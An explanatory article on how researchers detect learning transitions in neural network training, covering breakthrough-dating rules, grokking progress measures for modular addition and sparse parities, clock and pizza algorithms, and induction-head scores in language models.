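# Detecting learning transitions in neural network training with and without a named skill

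## What a learning transition is and two ways to detect one

A learning transition is a comparatively fast change, during a neural network's training, in what the network can do or how it computes. The usual measure of progress improves smoothly throughout training, but individual abilities, and the internal mechanisms behind them, sometimes appear within a small fraction of a run. Some researchers look for these transitions by tracking an ability they named beforehand. Others watch general quantities for a sudden change, without specifying what the network is learning.

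*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for explaining neural networks, places learning transitions under developmental interpretability, which studies a network's training history as well as the finished network. The questions it lists include whether the growth of an ability can be described as a series of transitions, and which stages come before a given mechanism forms.

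### Training, behaviour and internal structure

A neural network computes its output from its input using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The networks in this literature are mostly language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign probabilities to the possible values of a missing token, usually the next one. Training begins with random weights. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text, computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gave the correct token a low probability, and shifts the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. A run may last thousands or millions of steps. At intervals, engineers save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that step, and researchers who study transitions mostly compare checkpoints from one run.

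Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which determine which other tokens each token draws information from. A circuit is a set of heads and other components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

A change in a model's behaviour shows in its answers, but detecting a change in its structure requires examining its components, and the two need not happen at the same step. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) measured both while training BERT, a model that fills in masked words. For structure, they measured how often attention heads link a word to its grammatical parent in the sentence, using the head that best tracks each grammatical relation. For behaviour, they used BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical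 and one ungrammatical sentence, and counted how often the model gave the grammatical one a higher probability. The attention score spiked first, and the grammar score turned sharply upward afterwards, while the loss was still falling steeply. When the researchers added a penalty that discouraged this kind of attention, neither score showed a clear break. This is better evidence that the model's grammatical ability depends on the attention structure than the order of events alone.

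### Locating the start of a transition

To say that one change came before another, one needs a rule for dating them. Chen and colleagues take any measurement f that they can compute at successive checkpoints, choose a distance D in training steps, and define the start of the breakthrough as the step t that maximises

[f(t + D) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − D)]

The first bracket is the gain over the D steps after t, and the second is the gain over the D steps before t. Their difference is largest where a flat curve turns upward, so the rule approximates the point of greatest acceleration. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) applies the same expression to the loss of individual examples. The expression as printed suits a score that rises. When applied to a falling loss, it picks out the step where the fall levels off, so it needs a minus sign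 in front to find where the fall begins.

The answer depends on D. Suppose that a skill improves along a logistic curve, the standard S-shape, with its midpoint at step 2,000 and a time constant of 200 steps, which means that it climbs from 10% to 90% of its full height in about 880 steps. With D = 100 the rule puts the start at step 1,732, and with D = 200 at step 1,718. With D = 1,000 it puts the start at step 1,418, when the skill has made only 5% of its eventual gain. For a logistic curve there is an exact solution: if m is the midpoint and s the time constant, the start t satisfies

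cosh((m − t)/s) = (1 + √(5 + 4·cosh(D/s))) / 2

As D shrinks towards zero the start settles about 1.32 time constants before the midpoint; as D grows it drifts earlier without limit.

Making D very small does not solve this, because measurements are noisy. In this example, the expression peaks at about 2.4% of the skill's full height when D = 100 and about 79% when D = 1,000, but random error in the individual measurements disturbs the result by the same amount in both cases. A short window therefore risks picking out a random fluctuation instead of a transition, while a long one dates real transitions too early and merges neighbouring ones. Checkpoint spacing also limits how small D can be. Chen and colleagues fill in missing values from the nearest checkpoints, but in MultiBERTs, a public set of BERT runs with coarser checkpoints, they could see only that the attention score had risen and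 flattened within the first 20,000 steps, not when it spiked.

The rule also doesn't test whether a transition happened, because some step always maximises the expression, even on a straight line with a little noise. Chen and colleagues therefore checked two ways their own breaks could have been artefacts. Measures such as accuracy count an answer only once it crosses a threshold, which can make gradual improvement look like a jump, so they replaced accuracy with continuous scores. The optimiser might also have moved the weights unusually far in those steps, so they replotted the curves against the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point and the approximate length of the path travelled. The breaks remained after all these changes. Other abilities develop without a break. *In-Context Algebra* (2025), a study of models that complete algebraic facts from others in the same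 prompt, scores each hypothesised mechanism at every checkpoint. Copying a fact emerged with a sharp drop in loss, but recognising identity elements and ruling out impossible answers improved together, with no sharp transition.

Many papers on this subject use "phase transition" where others use "breakthrough", "break" or "emergence"; Chen and colleagues use all four interchangeably. The term comes from physics, where it means an abrupt change in the large-scale behaviour of a system with very many interacting parts, such as water turning to steam. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) traces its use for neural networks back to the 1990s, when physicists described perceptrons, very simple networks, whose behaviour changes sharply at a critical ratio of training examples to weights. Work on language models generally uses the term more loosely. In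 *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) adopt a definition that covers any sudden qualitative shift caused by varying a control parameter, which can be the training step. Used this way, the term implies a fast change but not the other properties a physicist would expect.

### Twenty skills and one smooth curve

Even if transitions are common, the loss curve need not be full of visible ones. For example, suppose a model learns twenty skills. Each lowers the loss by 0.1 in total, following the same logistic curve as before, with its time constant of 200 steps. The midpoints are 200 steps apart, from step 200 to step 4,000. Together, the skills lower the loss by 2.0.

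Since a new skill worth 0.1 starts every 200 steps, the total falls at about 0.1/200 = 0.0005 per step. Between steps 1,100 and 3,100 the rate stays within 1% of this value, and the ripple from individual skills is less than a millionth of its size. This is because each skill is learned over so many steps that four or five are always well underway, and even at its steepest a skill supplies only a quarter of the current fall. The average curve therefore looks like a straight line. Applied to that curve, the rule for dating a start returns one step near the beginning of training, when the first skills start, and misses the other nineteen starts. Testing the tenth skill alone, however, shows that it is 12% learned at step 1,600, half learned at step 2,000 and 88% learned at step 2,400.

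The average loss is smooth because the individual transitions overlap. With their midpoints 2,000 steps apart, the average becomes a staircase, falling almost twenty times as fast at a midpoint as halfway between two of them. A skill that matters for a large share of the text can also cause a visible drop in the average, such as the steep drop in BERT's loss. The induction circuit, a pair of cooperating attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, also forms during a transition visible in the loss curve.

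Real skills differ in size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes a model in which abilities come in discrete units. Until the network learns a unit, that unit adds to the loss in proportion to how often the data require it. If the frequencies have a heavy tail, with a few common units and very many rare ones, and the network learns the common ones first, the total loss can again be smooth while each rare ability arrives abruptly. In this case the loss falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly, as it does in practice.

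Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for the same pattern in real training. They trained a model of 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens, recorded the loss on each token of a fixed validation set at successive checkpoints, and fitted a logistic curve to each token's loss history. The fit gives a learning time (the midpoint), a sharpness and the size of the drop. Tokens differed mainly in learning time. After the researchers aligned the curves at their midpoints, the drops had nearly the same shape. The rate at which the overall loss fell was approximately the distribution of learning times smoothed by that common shape. They repeated the analysis with different amounts of data and model sizes, over more than 110 runs in all, and found the same result.

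Their synthetic experiment most resembles the twenty skills. They trained a small transformer for 400,000 steps on arithmetic expressions of length one to ten, with every length equally common. The overall validation loss fell in a nearly straight line, while the loss curves for each length dropped in order, shortest first.

This is good evidence that a smooth total loss can be the sum of localised drops, though the method is somewhat biased towards that conclusion. The researchers describe each token by one dominant transition, and a logistic curve with low sharpness can fit a gradual decline fairly well. A token is also not the same as a skill, and Kangaslahti and colleagues argue that predicting one token may take several skills, so its loss curve is already a sum. They therefore look for hidden breakthroughs, which are sharp falls in the loss for some examples or along some directions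 in the weights while the average stays flat.

### A known quantity or an automatic search

Kangaslahti and colleagues call the usual procedure top-down. The researcher defines a concept or skill, measures it throughout training and looks for sudden changes. Their own procedure is bottom-up. It groups pieces of data whose loss changes at similar times, and the researcher then looks for what the members of each group have in common. A top-down search misses abilities that nobody thought to measure, while a bottom-up search finds a point in training or a cluster of data that the researcher still has to interpret.

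Physicists faced the same choice earlier. The state of a physical system has far too many dimensions to inspect directly, so they traditionally look for an order parameter, a single quantity that takes clearly different values in different phases. Density works for water and steam because it jumps at the boiling point. Finding a good order parameter takes intuition and prior understanding of the system. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues see the same difficulty in language models, where researchers have hand-picked the quantities to track, for example by first extracting a circuit. They warn that this approach can miss transitions or create spurious ones.

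The alternative is to locate the boundary from data. Arnold and Schäfer (2022), in *Replacing neural networks by optimal analytical predictors*, analyse three widely used methods for this. All three start from samples of the system's state at many values of a tuning parameter such as temperature, but they differ in what else the physicist must supply.

- Supervised learning needs examples from deep inside each of two phases, with labels. A classifier learns to tell them apart, and the boundary lies where its average verdict changes fastest as the parameter moves.
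- Learning by confusion needs no true labels. The physicist splits the range at every possible point, labels the two sides as if they were different phases and trains a classifier for each split. Accuracy is trivially perfect when all the data fall on one side; apart from that it peaks where the split coincides with a real boundary.
- The prediction-based method needs only the parameter values. A model learns to guess the temperature from the state. Within a phase the states look alike and the guesses hardly move, so a sudden shift in the guesses marks the boundary.

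For all three, Arnold and Schäfer derived the best possible answer directly from the probability distributions of the states, so no network needs to be trained. They also note that further analysis is needed to tell whether a peak marks a true phase transition or a crossover, a milder change of regime. One such analysis is finite-size scaling, which examines how the change behaves as the system grows. In a more recent variant, *Attention to Order* (Özönder, 2025) recovered a known critical temperature from two by-products of training a transformer: a jump in its training loss and a rise in the entropy of its attention (roughly, how widely the attention spreads).

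Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues applied the automatic approach to language models. For each candidate point, they pool the model's output probabilities over L neighbouring settings on each side and compute a statistical distance between the two pools. Local peaks in this distance mark transitions. The window L has the same role as D in the rule for a single score. At L = 1 and a fine grid, the distance reduces to the Fisher information, a standard measure of how sensitive a distribution is to a small change in its parameter. Longer windows give higher peaks and are less affected by outliers.

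### What a researcher must supply

The methods for neural networks also vary in how much prior knowledge they require, and skill-based measures and skill-agnostic detectors are best seen as points on a scale. The table lists them from most prior knowledge to least.

| Supplied in advance | Typical measure | What a change in it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| A finished account of a mechanism | A mechanism score, which says how fully that mechanism is present; some serve as progress measures, which move smoothly before a visible jump in performance | This mechanism is forming |
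| Labels for a chosen property or task | A test set, or a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the property from the model's internal activations) | The ability has appeared, or the property has become readable |
| Monitored examples (a fixed set of inputs), without labels | Loss on each example, or distance between the outputs of successive checkpoints | Something that affects these examples has changed |
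| Only the weights and the training loss | The local learning coefficient, which is lower when there are more ways to change the weights without raising the loss | The shape of the loss around the weights has changed |

Even the search in the last row depends on assumptions. The loss is always measured on some body of text, and the researcher still chooses the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the size of change that counts as a boundary. Choosing which examples to monitor adds more assumptions. A set with no computer code will show little of a model's progress in programming, and Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues found that different prompts gave different transition times within the same training run. Prior knowledge can also enter through a method's settings. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the settings of their clustering procedure for its performance on an addition task whose skills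 they already knew, then used similar values, scaled to the number of tokens, on English text.

Skill-based studies sometimes find changes that nobody had named. When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention in BERT, they found a break in the plain loss at around step 6,000, earlier than in normal training, and their grammar measures did not explain it. They called this break the alternative strategy onset. They then tested what it might be and found that the model had begun to predict masked words better from longer stretches of context.

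## Scores built from a solved algorithm

Skill-based measures are most precise when researchers know exactly how a network solves a task. So far this has happened mostly with small networks and arithmetic or logical puzzles, where researchers can work out the whole algorithm from the weights and build a mechanism score from it. Two papers from 2022 and 2023 established this approach, and much later work either extends it to similar tasks or tries to avoid its drawbacks.

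### Progress behind a flat loss

The term "progress measure" comes from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), which studied networks trained on sparse parities. The input is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k particular bits. Nothing in the input marks which bits matter, and with n = 40 and k = 3 there are 9,880 possible sets of three. Finding only one or two of the right bits doesn't help predict the label, because on random inputs they match it exactly half the time. The error therefore stays near chance for a long stretch of training and then drops suddenly.

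Barak and colleagues argued that training steadily strengthens the correct solution from early on, rather than wandering at random until it happens to find the right bits. They attributed this to what they call a Fourier gap, which a single hidden unit can illustrate. Suppose the unit adds up its weighted inputs and switches on when the total is positive. Gradient descent changes the weight on bit i in proportion to the average, over inputs that switch the unit on, of the label times bit i. If bit i is one of the k that matter, it cancels its own copy in the label (since its square is 1) and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, the result is a product of k + 1 bits. With suitable starting weights, the shorter product has the larger average. For example, with n = 41, k = 2 and equal starting weights, the first update changes each of the two relevant weights 39 times as much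 as any other weight.

The relevant weights can thus outgrow the rest while the loss barely changes. A quantity that tracks this growth is a progress measure. Barak and colleagues derived theirs by analysing theoretically how training would behave on this task.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) instead worked out the algorithm a trained network used, then built their measures from it. The task was modular addition, which here means finding the remainder when a + b is divided by 113, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 112. The network, a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons, took "a b =" as input and predicted the answer at the equals sign. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They trained for 40,000 steps with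 weight decay, a penalty that continually shrinks the weights. Every step used the whole training set, so one epoch is one step.

These networks show grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. Training accuracy soon reaches 100% while test accuracy stays low, as expected of a network that has memorised its examples. Then, after around 10,000 steps, test accuracy rises to nearly 100%.

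The network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered places each number on a circle and adds angles. For a frequency k, increasing a number by 1 increases its angle by w = 2πk/113.

1. The embedding, the table that converts each input token into a list of numbers, turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values and combine the products into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
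 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights combine these two values into
 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)
4. The network adds up the results for several frequencies. The total is the logit for c, the score that the network converts into a probability, and it is highest when c is the correct remainder.

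This network relied on five frequencies: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would be enough in principle, since its cosine equals 1 only at the right answer, but the margin over some wrong answers would be tiny. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. With all five frequencies, equally weighted, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right one scores 5.

Several tests support this account. Five cosine waves of this form explained 95% of the variance in the logits for all 113³ combinations of a, b and c. Replacing the network's logits with the fitted waves lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the logits that the waves left out was slightly hurting performance. Simple products of sines and cosines at a single frequency described most neurons (433 of 512) well. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply, but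 removing any other frequency did not. Deleting the ten directions in the neurons' output that carry the five sines and five cosines raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues then turned these ablations into two measures that they could compute at every checkpoint. For a fixed candidate c, the logits form a table with 113 rows for a and 113 columns for b, and a Fourier transform rewrites that table as a sum of waves. To get the restricted loss, they kept only the constant term and the 20 terms for the five key frequencies (four products of sines and cosines for each), zeroed the rest and measured the loss again. A low restricted loss means that the circular algorithm alone can do the task. To get the excluded loss, they removed only the key frequencies and measured the loss on the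 training examples. Memorised answers should be spread over many waves, so losing a few should hardly affect them. A high excluded loss therefore means that the network's correct answers on its training data depend on the circular algorithm.

The two measures divided training into three phases, followed by a stable period.

| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
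|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | begins to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For 8,000 steps, neither the training loss nor the test loss showed that the network was replacing one solution with another. Test performance jumped during cleanup, after the circuit had formed, as the network lost what it had memorised. Using test accuracy, the usual signal, would therefore date the learning of the algorithm thousands of steps too late.

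Nanda and colleagues attributed the cleanup to weight decay, because the circular solution does the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs. To support this, they showed that less weight decay delayed grokking and that their networks did not grok without some form of regularisation. However, this explanation does not cover every case. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) note in *Two Speeds of Learning* that other researchers have produced grokking on modular addition without weight decay, and that the overall size of the weights rose during the transition. Nanda and colleagues also found that the delay disappeared with enough training examples, with the training and test losses dropping together.

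The ablations alter the output of a saved checkpoint, so they show what the network relies on at that step but not whether the circuit's growth caused the later jump. Testing that requires intervening in training, as Chen and colleagues did when they suppressed syntactic attention in BERT.

### What the method costs

Computing either loss requires knowing the network's algorithm and which frequencies it uses. The task does not favour any particular frequency, because 113 is prime and renumbering the inputs can turn any frequency into any other. Even a researcher who knew the circular algorithm could not have computed the restricted loss at step 3,000 without first looking at the finished network to see which five frequencies it used. These losses can therefore be used to date the growth of a mechanism in retrospect, but not to detect one that nobody yet understands.

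A third measure in the same paper, the Gini coefficient, requires less prior knowledge of the algorithm. This standard index of inequality measures how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, whichever ones they are. It still assumes that frequencies are the right way to describe the network, and it rose sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss was already falling.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledged most of these limitations. Their analysis took much manual work, and their measures apply to small networks on one task. They also could not predict when test accuracy would jump. A falling restricted loss shows that a circuit is forming, but no value of that loss marks the point at which test accuracy must rise. Researchers later built a similar measure for composing the elements of a mathematical group, such as permutations, but they needed the algebra specific to that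 task.

### A different algorithm for the same sum

An algorithm worked out from one network may not describe another, because the second network may solve the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, meaning that how much one position drew from another did not depend on the numbers there. Both learned to place the numbers on circles, but they used the circles differently.

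The ordinary transformer used the algorithm above, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock and which requires multiplying the representations of a and b. Attention can do this multiplication. The transformer with constant attention averaged the two points instead. The midpoint of two points on a circle lies at half the sum of their angles, so it contains the answer, but a + b and a + b + 59 have the same remainder and give midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. Each answer therefore corresponds to a pair of opposite slices, which is why this algorithm is called the "pizza". The network has to treat the two slices as one, which ordinary neurons can easily do with an operation like taking an absolute value.

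The two algorithms leave different traces in the logits:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance from the midpoint of a and b to the centre. When a and b lie almost opposite each other, this distance is small and the slice is hard to identify. Several circles make up for this because a pair that is opposite on one is usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the pizza network, accuracy fell to 32.8%; with three circles it was 91.4%.

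Their figures also show that a formula for the wrong algorithm can fit fairly well. On the isolated circles of the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, but the clock formula still explained about 75%. A researcher who knew only the clock algorithm might have concluded that the network was using a noisy version of it.

The restricted loss would not have revealed the mistake. The factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| averages about 0.64 over all pairs, and its variation around that average produces waves that the restricted loss discards. This leaves 0.64 · cos(w(a + b − c)), which is a clock at reduced strength. If a pizza formed during training, the restricted loss would therefore probably fall much as it does for a clock, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network had learned to multiply rather than average.

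To tell the pizza and clock algorithms apart automatically, Zhong and colleagues made two further scores. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the logits respond to small changes in a's embedding and in b's; it was 99% for the pizza network and 33% for the clock. Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on a − b; it was 0.17 for the pizza and 0.85 for the clock. Using these scores to compare separately trained networks, they found a sharp switch from one algorithm to the other as attention strength or network width changed, rather than between steps of a single run. Some networks used neither algorithm, with embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves, and many ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel. The scores help only with algorithms that someone has already worked out.

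Whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms depends on the level of detail at which they are described. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examined a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. Each of three clusters of its neurons responded to numbers at roughly regular intervals, such as about every fourth number, and combining the clusters left one answer. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several divisors, but the intervals here are only approximate. A clock network showed the same pattern. If this more abstract description holds generally, a mechanism score based on it would cover both networks, while a score based on how the neurons combine a and b would separate them. The researcher has to decide which level matters before building the score.

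### Tracking grokking and explaining it

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) objected in *Beyond Progress Measures* that existing progress measures record properties that weight decay produces in a network, without a proof of why those properties appear or why they should raise test accuracy. In their account, weight decay pushes the embeddings of the numbers towards even spacing, and the arrangement of the training examples then limits how much the network can generalise.

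To test the second part, they used addition modulo 97 and withheld whole regions of the table of pairs from training. Test accuracy reached 100% with randomly chosen examples. It peaked at 99% when a square block about 30 numbers wide was missing, and at 57% when the block was about 60 wide. It stayed below 8% when a missing strip covered roughly two thirds of the rows. These results show that a network can memorise its training data and still never grok fully. They are weaker evidence about the effect of the data's arrangement, because the researchers drew 30% of the pairs outside the missing region, so a larger gap also meant fewer training examples.

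From the first part, Gu and colleagues derived a simpler measure, the main embedding difference, which is the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers:

MED = (1/p) · Σ ‖φ(i + 1) − φ(i)‖

Here p is the modulus, φ(i) is the embedding of i, and the sum runs over all p numbers. The measure needs no Fourier transform, and its curve closely followed the test loss for four different moduli. But it doesn't explain more than the restricted loss. If the embeddings lie on a circle of radius r with frequency k, those of consecutive numbers are 2r·sin(πk/p) apart, so the measure depends on which frequency a run uses and on a radius that weight decay shrinks in any case. It also fails as a signal in deeper networks. When Gu and colleagues added layers to the transformer, test accuracy swung wildly while the main embedding difference kept falling.

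The objection does apply to part of the earlier work. The restricted loss rests on a tested account of how the finished network adds, but Nanda and colleagues had only a plausible explanation of why training replaces memorisation with that algorithm. Knowing how the network adds is enough to date a transition, but predicting whether one will occur requires knowing why training makes the switch.

### Measures that need no solved algorithm

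In a May 2026 paper, Chou and colleagues track learning without using a solved algorithm. They divide any network into an encoder, which is everything up to the last hidden layer, and a readout, the final layer that turns that layer's activations into logits. They then measure how quickly each part improves, using four kinds of measure.

- The critical dimension describes how well the encoder separates the answers. All inputs with the same answer form a cloud of points in the last hidden layer. The researchers project the clouds onto random subspaces with fewer and fewer dimensions, and the critical dimension is roughly the smallest number at which a flat boundary still separates them at least half the time. Lower is better. Two clouds can have a perfect boundary between them and still score badly if they overlap when viewed from most directions.
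- A set of geometric measures breaks that result down into the size of the clouds, their number of dimensions and how their positions and shapes line up with one another.
- A linear probe, trained on the same examples as the network, shows how accurate a good readout could be with the current encoder. If the probe does much better than the network itself, the readout is at fault.
- Kernel alignment compares how similar the activations of two inputs are with whether the inputs share an answer. Under simplifying assumptions, it is proportional to how fast a new readout would initially learn from those activations. If alignment is much higher on training examples than on test examples, the readout is learning mainly from features that suit the training set.

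They applied these measures to modular addition with modulus 113, composition of permutations of five objects, and sparse parities with n = 40 and k = 3. For each task, they trained a simple feedforward network and a transformer with three random seeds. They counted grokking as starting when test accuracy passes 5% of its final maximum (60% accuracy for parities, where chance is 50%).

The critical dimension began to fall well before grokking began. By then, depending on the task and network, it had completed about 20% to 80% of its total fall on training inputs and about 5% to 50% on test inputs. This counts against a strict version of the earlier "lazy-to-rich" account, in which the features stay nearly fixed until grokking starts and then reorganise. The readout followed a different course. In the permutation task with the feedforward network, for example, the gap in alignment between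 training and test examples was largest around when training accuracy peaked, and it disappeared as grokking finished. Networks trained so that they did not grok had much smaller gaps.

This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' finding, based on the restricted loss, that the useful change is gradual and starts early. The agreement is stronger for some networks than for others. Where only 5% of the improvement on test inputs came before onset, the change was close to the sudden one that the researchers argue against. The parity transformer is also weak evidence, because only one of its three runs showed clear grokking.

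The method can also be used without a known algorithm. Earlier researchers had produced grokking on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by enlarging the initial weights and training on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. Chou and colleagues found that before the late rise in test accuracy, the critical dimension was increasing and the probe's accuracy was falling, so the encoder was getting worse. The delay disappeared with normal initial weights and more data. The delayed jump on MNIST therefore reflects an unusual training setup, which a score built for modular addition could not have shown.

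The critical dimension, the geometric measures and the alignment all group inputs by their correct answers, so someone must still choose a task and label its data. These measures are therefore not skill-agnostic, but they remove the need to know how the network does the task. Other researchers have gone further in that direction, with measures of weight sparsity or of statistical dependence among activations, and have used grokking as a test case for a covariance-based detector.

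Chou and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are harder to interpret in terms of the task than those of Barak or Nanda, which they consider a natural drawback of generality. The geometric measures showed the feedforward networks and the transformers changing in opposite ways on the same tasks, but did not identify the algorithm that either one used. It is also unclear whether better-aligned cloud shapes make the answers easier or harder to separate, because the main text says easier at one point and the appendix says harder. When the researchers computed the critical dimension for every pair of answers, the networks that had grokked developed patterns unlike those in the networks that had learned without grokking. Nanda and colleagues had traced this kind of structure in modular addition to five frequencies, but Chou and colleagues left the patterns uninterpreted, as a starting point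 for later work.

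## Tracking a named skill in language models

Nobody has worked out a complete algorithm for a skill as broad as grammar in a language model, so researchers cannot track such a skill with a measure like the restricted loss. They use measures that require less knowledge of the algorithm: behavioural tests of the model's outputs, linear probes that read a property from its activations, and mechanism scores for partly understood circuits. A mechanism score in a language model may be based on what two attention heads do, whereas in the arithmetic networks it was based on the whole algorithm.

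### Behavioural tests

A behavioural test needs only the probabilities that the model gives to text. Most scores rise as a model gets better at predicting text in general, so these tests usually compare two inputs that differ in little besides the skill, as in BLiMP. An average over many such tests can hide changes in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues broke down BERT's BLiMP average by type of sentence and found that most types improved clearly at the step where the average turned upward, but some had got worse earlier, when the syntactic attention appeared.

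Researchers can also track the skill of using a given length of context by comparing a language model with simpler n-gram models. An n-gram model predicts a word from how often it followed the previous n − 1 words in a body of text, so with n = 1 it uses only how common each word is. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes a 2024 study in which Chang and colleagues correlated the predictions of small language models, with about 124 million weights, with those of n-gram models throughout training. The language models were most similar to the n = 1 model at around step 1,000, and their similarity to the models with n = 2, 3, 4 and 5 then peaked in that order.

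A transition may not occur at the same point in every training run. Trott tracked the choice between "I gave him the ball" and "I gave the ball to him" in Pythia, a public series of language models with saved checkpoints, and compared runs with different random seeds. At first, preferences showed little or no correlation across runs. After 0.5 to 1 billion tokens they quickly became similar, then diverged for a while, and in the larger models they converged again. Larger models also reached the first convergence earlier.

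### The induction circuit and its scores

The best-known mechanism scores in language models track the induction circuit, which continues a sequence of the form "A B … A" with B. For example, if a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, the circuit predicts "Curie" next, assuming each name is one token.

1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, gives most of its attention at each position to the token just before it. At "Curie" it adds information about "Marie" to the activations, which then encode both "Curie" and the token that came before it.
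2. An induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token, the second "Marie", with the previous-token information at every earlier position. The match is at "Curie", so most of the head's attention goes there.
3. The induction head raises the logit of the token it attends to, which makes "Curie" more likely as the next token.

The circuit needs two layers because a head computes the attention between two positions only from the activations at those positions. Without a previous-token head in an earlier layer, the activations at "Curie" contain nothing about "Marie". The rule works for any A and B, so researchers can test for it on random tokens, where knowing the language doesn't help.

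Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this account into scores that they could compute at every checkpoint.

- The previous-token score is a head's average attention from each token to the one just before it, on ordinary training text.
- The prefix-matching score uses 25 random tokens, repeated four times in a row. It is the head's average attention from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier copies. In "A B … A", this is the attention from the second A to B.
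- The copying score, also on random tokens, compares how much a head raises the logit of the token it attends to with how much it raises all the others.
- The in-context learning score describes the behaviour of the whole model. It measures how much better the model predicts text when it has more of the preceding text to go on:

score = (loss at the 500th token) − (loss at the 50th token)

The in-context learning score is averaged over many text samples, and a more negative score means more in-context learning. A score of −0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50 (in the geometric mean, since e^0.4 ≈ 1.49). Many researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly to mean learning a task from examples in the prompt, which this score does not isolate.

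Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as any head that does both prefix matching and copying on random tokens. Later work, such as *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), uses the same two properties. The definition doesn't specify how the head finds the token to copy, and there is more than one way. In OpenAI's GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of an alternative in which an earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one. A researcher who tracked only the previous-token score could miss this version of the circuit, while the prefix-matching score would detect both versions.

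### A transition in loss, behaviour and attention

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, each trained once. The small models had one to six layers, and some had only attention while others also had the usual layers of neurons. They saved 200 checkpoints of each small model and trained a second set of small models on books alone. Six larger models had 13 million to 13 billion weights, with 14 or 15 checkpoints each.

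In every model with more than one layer, most in-context learning appeared in a narrow window early in training, which the researchers put at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Before the window, the loss at token 500 was lower than at token 50 by less than 0.15. Afterwards the gap stayed at about 0.4 for the rest of training. During the window, the prefix-matching scores of some heads rose abruptly and the average loss briefly fell faster, leaving a visible bump in the loss curve. The one-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and acquired little in-context learning.

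Changes in the loss on individual tokens also fit the mechanism. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better during the window at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. This error would be expected from an induction head but not from a general improvement in prediction.

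Timing alone is weaker evidence than this agreement suggests. All models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order, so their similar transition times are not independent observations. The six larger models had checkpoints at doubling intervals, and for the four smallest of them, only one checkpoint, at about 4.3 billion tokens, falls inside the window. Olsson and colleagues also raised the possibility that the models might at that point learn to combine heads across layers in general, which would allow induction heads and other useful circuits to form together.

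They therefore changed the architecture. Each position in a transformer has a key, a vector that heads at later positions compare with their own query to decide how much to attend to it. In the modified "smeared key" models, each head could blend the key at position j with the key of the token before it:

new k(j) = σ(α) · k(j) + (1 − σ(α)) · k(j − 1)

Here α is a number the head learns in training, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. The key at "Curie" can now include "Marie" without a previous-token head, so a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than before. This is good evidence that ordinary one-layer models don't acquire in-context learning because they can't match on the preceding token. It does not isolate induction completely, since the change also helps with any other computation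 that uses the preceding token.

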